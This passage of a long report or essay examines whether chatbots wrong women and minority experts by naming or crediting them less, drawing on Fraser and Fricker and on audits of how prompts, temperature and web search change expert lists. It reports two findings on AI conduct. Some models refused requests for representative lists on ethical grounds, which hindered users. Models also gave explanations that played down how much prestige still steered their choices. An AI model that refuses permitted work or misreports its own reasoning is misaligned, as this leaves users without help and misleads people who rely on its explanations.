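The phrase "beyond what differences in contribution explain" is harder to apply. Audits match people by fame, which may understate women's contributions. But some differences in contribution are real and have unfair causes. A woman who published less because she did most of the childcare has contributed less to the journals, and a model that names her less often for that reason is reflecting a real difference in contribution. The injustice is in how her household or her employer divided the work. Nobody has a measure that cleanly separates understated contributions from smaller ones, so the evidence for a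 gap that fame doesn't explain is stronger than the evidence for a gap that contribution doesn't explain.

### Whether the wrong is already on the books

Fraser treats being overlooked and being stereotyped as separate injustices. Her examples of cultural injustice include nonrecognition, in which a culture's authoritative ways of representing people make someone invisible, and disrespect, in which public stereotypes or everyday encounters routinely disparage them. Her fuller definition, however, refers to patterns that disparage people's distinctive characteristics, and an omission need not disparage anything. Someone who relies on her to argue that overlooking people wrongs them therefore has to show that it keeps them from taking part as peers. This is plausible for lists of experts, since a scientist whom nobody calls has less say in public discussion of her own subject.

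A critic may agree that omission isn't stereotyping but call it an ordinary allocative harm. Visibility looks like a resource. Auditors can count it and calculate each group's share, and Gillani and Baig could put a dollar value on the effect of a doctor's name. Engelmann and Susser describe a view on which status, dignity and self-respect are also goods to distribute. They contrast it with Iris Marion Young's view that it mistakes relationships between people for things people possess.

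It helps to ask whether the good in question is scarce. According to Fricker, goods such as wealth and health care suit a distributive treatment because they are finite and people compete for them. But a listener should believe each speaker as far as the evidence warrants, and believing one doesn't leave less credibility for the others.

On a list of five, one more woman means one fewer man. Here the critic is largely right. Someone left off the list loses an opportunity, and an auditor who reported an allocative harm and then a separate harm of invisibility would probably be counting much of the same loss twice. Credit for a quotation is more like credibility, because naming Walker takes no other author's place and it's clear who should get the credit.

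Denying someone credit can also seem unfair when no money is at stake. Nettie Stevens died in 1912, so no textbook can affect her career now, yet it makes sense to say that crediting her discovery to Wilson alone is unfair to her. Getting history right and encouraging women who study biology today are good reasons to correct the textbooks, but they don't fully explain the complaint. A textbook that gave the wrong address for her laboratory would also be inaccurate, and hardly anyone would call that unfair to Stevens.

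A lost fee also doesn't rule out an injury to someone's standing. Fraser describes a Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop. He has plenty of money, so redistribution wouldn't solve his problem. She contrasts him with a skilled white man who loses his factory job after a speculative merger, an injustice that has little to do with his status. She thinks nearly all disadvantaged groups suffer both kinds of injustice, and that neither reduces to the other. The pathologist may well have lost both a consulting fee and some of her say in a debate, and paying her the fee would not restore her say.

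There is also a distributive view on which gaps matter less. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* proposes a standard based on capabilities (what people are actually able to do) and sufficiency (everyone should have enough). On such a view, it might not matter that a chatbot names men more often if women can still get their findings to the people who need them. Perhaps the pathologist's work already reaches every forester who deals with chestnuts. Differential visibility is a comparison between groups, so a defender of the argument has to explain why the comparison matters once everyone has enough.

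### How far Fricker's concepts fit

The wrong could be an epistemic injustice if it is neither a stereotype nor a lost resource. Fricker uses the term for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. Her main example is testimonial injustice, in which a hearer, out of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murder, but the victim's father dismisses her with a remark about female intuition.

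This fits a language model poorly. The pathologist hasn't told the model anything, so a model that leaves her out hasn't discounted her word. Nor is there a prejudiced hearer in the usual sense. Fricker argues that innocent mistakes aren't testimonial injustice, even when they lower someone's credibility. She imagines a philosopher who looks up an acquaintance online, mistakes him for a medical doctor and discounts his opinion about ethics, when he is in fact an ethicist in a medical department. In Fricker's view, he is unlucky, but the philosopher has not done him an injustice. A model that omits someone because her name occurs in few documents looks more like this philosopher than like the father in the film.

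A closer fit is what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which people don't get to speak because nobody asks them. She puts Anderson's outdated list of witnesses in this category. A journalist who calls only the people a chatbot names could do the same to the experts it leaves out. But the concept doesn't cover Walker, because nobody has silenced her or doubted what she wrote. The user already has her words, only without her name attached.

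Fricker warns against stretching the idea. She accepts a second category, proposed by the philosopher David Coady, for people who get less than their fair share of education, expert advice or information. But she wants to keep the category for discrimination narrow, and thinks that other ways of rigging what people come to know usually deserve their own names. In *It is not enough to listen carefully*, Smith and Archer offer one such name, "epistemic attention deficit", for cases such as teachers who regularly hear middle-class pupils but not working-class ones, and reporters who seek out female experts less often than male ones. The second example closely resembles the chestnut case, but without a chatbot. The term is useful, but it can't tell us how much attention anyone should get, because calling something a deficit assumes we have already decided what a fair share is.

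### Harm when nobody is worse off than before

Hardly any journalists called the pathologist before chatbots existed. Suppose hardly any call her now. If harming someone means making her worse off than she was, the chatbot hasn't harmed her. It might even have helped her. She could go from one mention a year to ten while a man with the same record goes from one to forty.

Many philosophers prefer to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. On this test, a doctor who withholds a cure harms the patient, even if the patient gets no sicker. Choosing the alternative is difficult. Without a chatbot, the journalist might have reached the pathologist through a university press office, or might have called the same five famous people. If the alternative is a chatbot that named the pathologist, she is worse off, but every other specialist left off the list is also worse off than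 if the chatbot had named them.

If one overlooked person is wronged and the rest are not, the difference has to be that she had a claim to be mentioned. We should therefore compare the answer people got with one that treated her fairly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of erasure requires this kind of moral judgement, because somebody has to decide which alternative output is better and why. This solves the problem of the missing loss, but if we need to know what is fair before we can identify the harm, we can't use the harm as independent evidence that the distribution is unfair. For example, someone who doubts that women should get 30 percent of the mentions won't be persuaded by hearing that getting 12 percent harms women.

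(People can also be wronged without being harmed, as when a stranger naps in someone's empty house and leaves no trace. An unfair list might wrong the pathologist in that way if the journalist's article never ran.)

### Individuals, groups and readers

It is easy to say whom an uncredited quotation affects, because the words belong to one author, but much harder to say whom an omission from a list affects. Women would get an average of 1.5 places on a fair list of five, and they get 0.6 on the actual list. With 300 women in the field, an average woman's chance of appearing on any one list falls from 0.5 to 0.2 percent, so almost none of them can say that a fair list would have included her.

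A reduced chance can still be grounds for complaint. If a raffle organiser removed some of the tickets women had bought, the women would have been cheated even if none of them would have won. Fraser's account also supports this kind of claim, since she defends a right to pursue esteem on fair terms, not a right to receive it.

The wrong might instead fall on women as a group. The group's standing matters even to people who aren't on any list. Students who only hear from male experts may come to expect less of female ones, including women in other fields. But a group's share of mentions can't be all that matters, since putting Marie Curie's name on every list wouldn't help living women in physics. Engelmann and Susser explain that on Fraser's standard, a remedy must not leave some members of a group subordinate to others, so comparing the group with outsiders isn't enough.

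Readers lose something too. Fricker notes that a prejudiced hearer may miss out on a piece of knowledge, and a journalist who never hears of the pathologist misses out on her forty years of knowledge. This loss doesn't depend on group membership, since readers would miss just as much if the pathologist were a man with the same expertise. It is a reason to want chatbots to name knowledgeable people, but it adds to the case against unequal visibility only if the people they overlook know things that the people they name do not. That may often be so, for example when a student in Quito gets a list of advisers who have never worked in Ecuador.

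### Hard cases

Some people don't want to be named. The pathologist may dislike reporters or be hiding from a stalker. Elena Ferrante is the pen name of an Italian novelist, and a chatbot that told readers who she was would not be helping her. These cases are compatible with a claim to credit, but they show that the claim belongs to the author, who may decline to use it. Article 6bis likewise gives authors a right to claim authorship, not a duty.

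European law also protects obscurity to some extent. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask search engines to remove some results from searches for their names, although the public's interest can outweigh the request if, say, the person plays a role in public life. A similar line seems sensible for chatbots, between crediting the pathologist with a paper she published under her own name and telling strangers where she lives. A test of model recognition that rewards any correct, specific fact about a person would count both as successes, so a higher score isn't always better for the people involved.

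Becoming more visible can also harm a group. Honneth mentions in a note that people also exercise power by making others visible, from exposing them in conversation to the panopticon, the prison design that Michel Foucault studied, in which guards can watch every inmate. He sets such cases aside because his subject is the insult of looking through someone, but they matter for this report. Suppose a police force uses a model to identify anonymous bloggers, and the model is better at naming members of a persecuted minority. By a count of names alone, the minority is more visible than everyone else, but this visibility puts its members in danger.

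Attention can also replace acknowledgement in milder ways. Engelmann and Susser cite an article by Noble whose title describes "hyper-visibility" as a means of making Black women and girls invisible. The many struggling students called Maria in the stories from Shieh's study are a fictional example. People can reasonably want models to name them as authors, experts or colleagues. A ratio that counts every mention equally won't show whether models do this.

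Suppose a model omits half of all authors' names at random. This creates no differential visibility and, on Fraser's account, injures no one's status. Fricker would presumably call each omission bad luck. Yet Walker still goes uncredited half the time, and if authors have a claim to credit, carelessness is a poor excuse for ignoring it. The four premises therefore describe only part of what can be wrong with leaving out an author's name, namely the additional wrong that arises when omissions follow group membership.

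An omission can be worse when it stems from the author's group membership, even though the author loses the same line of credit either way. This is partly because biased omissions keep falling on the same people, whereas random ones even out across authors. The omission may also be part of what Fricker calls a systematic injustice, as opposed to an incidental one, because it is connected with disadvantages in other areas of the person's life, such as work, education and politics. A woman whom models overlook may already have been left off a paper or passed over for a prize.

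The last case is a man with the same record as the pathologist. He too has spent forty years in a government laboratory, and chatbots never name him either. If the models overlook him only because little has been written about him, he can't complain of discrimination. But he has as good a claim to credit for his papers as she does, and readers lose as much without him. Fraser adds that men can find it harder to win esteem when they take up work that a culture regards as feminine, so a man who studies infant nutrition might still have a complaint about status.

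It is less clear whether anyone is wronged when a model overlooks an advantaged group more often. GPT-3.5, for example, failed to name a larger share of the male Nobel laureates than of the female ones. If the wrong is treating people differently because of their group, and fame doesn't explain the gap, those men have the same complaint that women would have in the opposite case. If the wrong is lowering a group's standing, they have no complaint, because nobody thinks less of male scientists as a result. Fame probably does explain the gap in that test, but the choice between these two accounts also affects how to interpret other audits, including the one in which models preferred female doctors. The most consistent view seems to be that unequal treatment gives anyone a complaint, and a more serious one when the treatment adds to a disadvantage they already have.

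## What can be changed, and at what cost

Whether a chatbot names the chestnut pathologist depends on what people have written about her, how a company trained the model, what a web search returns, how the journalist words the question and what form answers take by default. People can change any of these. Every change has a downside for somebody, and some help only people the model can already recall.

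### The record and the training

Writing about the pathologist is the slowest remedy. New Wikipedia pages seem to have helped Claude recognise physicists, although models did not recognise women equally even when Wikipedia covered them equally. Volunteers have to write the pages, which won't affect the answers a model gives from memory until a company trains a new version. If models recognise people mainly through the things they have made, as Li and Shi's findings suggest, adding the pathologist's name to gardening guides about her blight-resistant tree could help her more than a page listing her awards.

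Developers can also change how often a model is trained on existing text. Models learn arbitrary facts through repetition, so repeating documents about little-known people should make those people easier to recall. But this uses computing time the developer could have spent on something else, and someone has to choose whom to favour. It would also expose some people who would rather not be found.

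### A test of three adjustments

Users can change a model's settings and prompt, though they can't retrain it. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested such changes in *Whose Name Comes Up? II*, presented at the data-mining conference KDD. They used the physics tasks and American Physical Society (APS) records from Barolo's audit to test 22 models. They queried 20 of these, including DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick, twice a day for 31 days from 19 December 2025. Because their budget was limited, they tested the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, for only ten days in October 2025. Stronger models have since overtaken all 22.

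The study used nine measures:

| Measure | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| Refusals | How often the model declines to answer |
| Validity | How often it returns a usable list |
| Duplicates | Repeated names within a list |
| Consistency | Overlap between one list and the next |
| Factual accuracy | Share of names that match an APS author |
| Connectedness | How far the people form a single network of coauthors |
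| Similarity | How alike their careers are |
| Diversity | How evenly the list is divided among groups |
| Parity | How closely the groups' shares match those among APS authors |

It is easy to confuse the last two. If p is a group's share of the list, q its share of the reference population and n the number of groups, then

Diversity = −Σ p log p / log n

Parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

In the chestnut example, where women are 30 percent of specialists, lists with different shares of women would score as follows:

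| Women on the list | Diversity | Parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 |

An evenly split list has the highest possible diversity score but a slightly lower parity score than the list with 12 percent women. A prompt that asks for balance can therefore improve one score and worsen the other, even if the model makes no mistakes.

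Without any adjustment, between 63 and 93 percent of the names matched an APS author, depending on the model. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest accuracy and almost the highest gender parity, at 0.69. Llama 3.3 70B was less accurate, at 85 percent, and had the lowest parity, at 0.54. So one model can have both higher accuracy and higher parity than another, although the comparison doesn't show what DeepSeek did differently. Making models bigger doesn't seem to raise parity, since smaller models had higher parity on average.

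All the models did poorly at naming people at the start of their careers. When the prompt asked for early-career physicists, only 15 percent of the names met that description, compared with 80 percent for senior physicists. The records may exaggerate the problem because they end in 2020, so a physicist who first published in an APS journal in 2021 would count as an error.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez report these starting scores but graph the effects of the adjustments without giving exact values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

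### More randomness

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks each fragment of text. Raising it seems a natural way to get less famous names, because it brings the probabilities of likely and unlikely fragments closer together. At temperature T, a fragment that had probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T).

Suppose a model is about to name a chestnut expert. At a temperature of 1, a famous geneticist has a 90 percent chance, the pathologist has a 1 percent chance, and 9,000 wrong continuations share the other 9 percent equally. Raising the temperature to 1.25 increases her chance only to 1.4 percent, while the chance of an error rises to 49 percent. At a temperature of 2, errors take up 96 percent and her chance falls to about a third of a percent. (Discarding the least likely fragments, as chatbots often do, prevents many of these errors.)

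Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested seven temperatures from 0 to 2. In most models, higher temperatures produced fewer usable lists, less accurate names and less overlap between lists, although accuracy rose slightly in the Gemini models. Diversity and parity hardly changed, because the models were naming different people from much the same groups.

### Asking for a more representative list

Espín-Noboa and Méndez also added requests about representation to the prompt asking for 100 leading physicists. Asking for equal numbers by gender or ethnicity made the lists more diverse in that respect but less accurate. A general request for a diverse list improved only gender diversity and also lowered accuracy. In News.at's *Forschende zeigen KI-Bias bei Expertensuche auf* (2026), an Austrian news report on the research, Espín-Noboa says there is still much room for improvement in diversity and balance.

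Lists limited to women lost the most accuracy of any gender request, while lists limited to men lost little, probably because the model has to replace more of its usual names to list only women. If its usual 100 names include 12 women, a men-only list needs 12 new names and a women-only list needs 88. Thousands of women have published in APS journals, so there are enough correct answers. But to fill the list, the model has to go far beyond the names it most readily produces to people it has learned less about, which makes it more likely to invent someone.

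Lists limited to Black scientists and to people with fewer than 1,000 citations also had very low accuracy, which supports this explanation. The request for little-cited people didn't mention gender or ethnicity, so obscurity alone seems to be enough to cause errors. The 2020 cut-off may add to the apparent loss for women if they make up a larger share of recent entrants to physics.

Women-only lists also had low parity, because most APS authors are men and a list without men can't resemble that group. Someone who has already booked four men for a panel and wants names of women has no reason to care about that score. The loss of accuracy does matter, because the organiser has to check every name.

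Models refused requests about representation more often, and a larger share of those refusals cited ethics. Some models' responses described selecting scientists with "perceived Black names" as racial stereotyping. Training a model to avoid stereotypes can therefore hinder users trying to find overlooked people. The wording may have caused some of the refusals, since few users would phrase a request that way, and asking for "Black physicists" might have led to fewer.

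A user can also change a list's diversity by stating a location, but Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that the trade-off depended on the country. Prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate lists. Prompts that mentioned Japan produced very accurate lists, but the people on them were similar to one another and mostly highly productive.

Telling a model to ignore fame works only partly. Jinadu and colleagues tried a mild instruction not to consider factors such as citation counts and institutional prestige, and a stronger one to judge papers only by their abstracts. These instructions reduced how often models mentioned prestige in their explanations far more than they reduced how often prestige changed the models' choices. A user who checked only the explanations would think the problem had mostly gone away. In GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mild instruction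 even increased how often prestige changed choices.

One possible reason is that the mild instruction, at least as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention where work was published. In a pilot with three small models, the place of publication had more influence than any other sign of prestige, while the authors' institutions had almost none. When a tool supplies the papers, hiding this information until the model has chosen would be more reliable. The model might still recognise a famous paper by its title, and this method wouldn't help someone who wants well-cited work.

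A gender headcount may not be the best target. *Designing Gender-Balanced Evaluation Committees with AI* compares headcount quotas with committees designed to cover the topics that women tend to study. In its simulations, the quotas often failed to achieve balance and sometimes disadvantaged the group they were meant to help. Academic committees differ from expert lists, but a journalist could borrow the idea by asking a model for someone who breeds resistant trees and someone who monitors forests, instead of five "leading experts". This might turn up people whom a general question misses, and the model wouldn't have to guess anyone's gender.

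### Searching for names

Web search should help with people a model can't recall. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested it only on the two Gemini models. They summarise it as improving technical quality while reducing diversity and parity, but their detailed results are less clear-cut. Accuracy rose modestly at best, perhaps because about 90 percent of the names were already correct. Both models usually returned fewer usable lists, and the lists varied more from one query to the next. Gender and ethnic diversity fell. Parity mostly stayed the same, but it declined slightly when the prompt asked for people similar to a real scientist.

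Web search may favour people who are already visible online, who tend to be senior or to work in richer countries. Combining search with requests for representation rarely helped. For lists limited to Black scientists, adding search lowered accuracy further.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* that, across 55,936 queries, search engines based on language models cited a wider range of websites than traditional ones did. They don't necessarily name more people, though, because ten different sites can all recommend the same five physicists.

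A chatbot could search a database of researchers instead of the open web. The database would contain the pathologist's papers even if no newspaper had mentioned her. In a master's thesis, Barolo proposed combining language models with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, papers and institutions. Espín-Noboa and Méndez also favour adapting models with such data, and recommend separating the steps of finding candidates, checking who they are and giving sources, so that people can trace errors.

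A model that looks researchers up in a database would still have to put them in some order. According to Computer Weekly's *Can LLMs understand scientists?*, Espín-Noboa became interested in language models after looking for keynote speakers on Google Scholar in 2021. The site ranked people by citations, which meant going through page after page of men. A database corrects the model's errors of recall, but whoever designs the ranking still decides who gets seen. The designer can, however, inspect and change the ranking, and could apply the exposure formulas that researchers developed for search engines.

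### A rule for naming authors

Developers can also change what a model does when the user gives no special instructions. For lists, a chatbot could rotate names among people with similar qualifications, or mention that hundreds of others work on the subject. Rotation would spread the calls more widely, at the cost of giving two journalists different answers to the same question. (Espín-Noboa and Méndez deliberately don't treat consistency as good or bad in itself.)

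To improve credit, models could by default name the author whenever an answer discusses an identifiable work, which would add only a few words. This would directly address a problem that Berman and colleagues found, that models tended to omit the author's name. A hint to mention the author largely fixed this when the prompt supplied the name.

The rule would do less for authors whom a model can't recall. Suppose it made GPT-5.1 as good at crediting authors unprompted as it is when asked directly. The share of quotations credited correctly would rise from 11.4 to 24.8 percent for Black women and from 18.3 to 34 percent for White men. Black women's rate would rise from 62 to 73 percent of White men's, but the gap would widen from 6.9 to 9.2 percentage points, so an auditor who reported only the gap in points would conclude that the rule had made things worse.

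A strict rule requiring a name every time could also encourage guessing. GPT-5.1 already attributed many quotations to the wrong person without being asked for a name. A better rule would let the model look up the author or note that it can't identify them. Such a note gives the author no credit, but it shows readers that a name is missing. Looking authors up takes time, and websites often misattribute quotations too.

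Some failures would remain even if the model followed the rule perfectly:

- A list of experts doesn't discuss anyone's work, so the rule doesn't apply.
- Naming the authors of a paper doesn't help a woman whose colleagues left her off it.
- A discovery isn't a work with an author on the cover, so an answer about sex chromosomes could still credit Wilson and leave out Stevens.
- If a report has 200 authors, a model that names the first one and adds "and colleagues" leaves 199 people uncredited.

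The rule should also use the name under which an author chose to publish, so that it doesn't expose someone like Elena Ferrante.

### Who should decide

Espín-Noboa told Computer Weekly that "agency should be on the user, not on the LLM". Her team hopes to build a tool that lets people choose which considerations matter to them. As an example of a company deciding badly for everyone, she cited Google's Gemini image generator, which after an update depicted America's founding fathers and Nazi soldiers as people of colour. In 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

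Gemini applied variety both to requests with no single correct answer, such as a picture of "a doctor", and to requests for particular people, such as the founding fathers. The varied pictures of the founding fathers were wrong because they misrepresented who those men were. A language model would make the equivalent error with names if it left someone off a list of the five most-cited authors for the sake of balance.

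User control suits open-ended requests, such as for someone to explain a dying tree, because only the user knows whether they want a famous name, a local one or someone who hasn't been on television before. But users who don't suspect that anyone is missing won't change the settings, so most lists will still follow the developer's default. And if the pathologist has a claim to fair consideration, it shouldn't depend on whether each journalist remembers to change the settings. The tests with physicists also suggest that user control works unevenly for now, since someone who wants only men gets an accurate list and someone who wants only women doesn't.

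It seems reasonable to divide these decisions between developers and users. Crediting Alice Walker for her own words shouldn't be a matter of taste, so developers should make it the default, and users who want a shorter answer can say so. Users should have more say over who appears on a list of experts, provided that the chatbot explains how it chose the names when they express no preference.

Outsiders need a way to check what the defaults do. Computer Weekly describes the major companies' testing as closely guarded, though OpenAI and Anthropic published audits of each other's models in August 2025. Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the magazine that outside researchers can often examine only a model's outputs. This is less of an obstacle for differential visibility than for many other problems, because the harm is in the outputs. But an auditor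 can't tell from outputs alone whether a model left someone out because the training text hardly mentioned her or because later training taught it to give shorter answers. A company could find that out by searching its own training data, and would then know which remedy to pay for.
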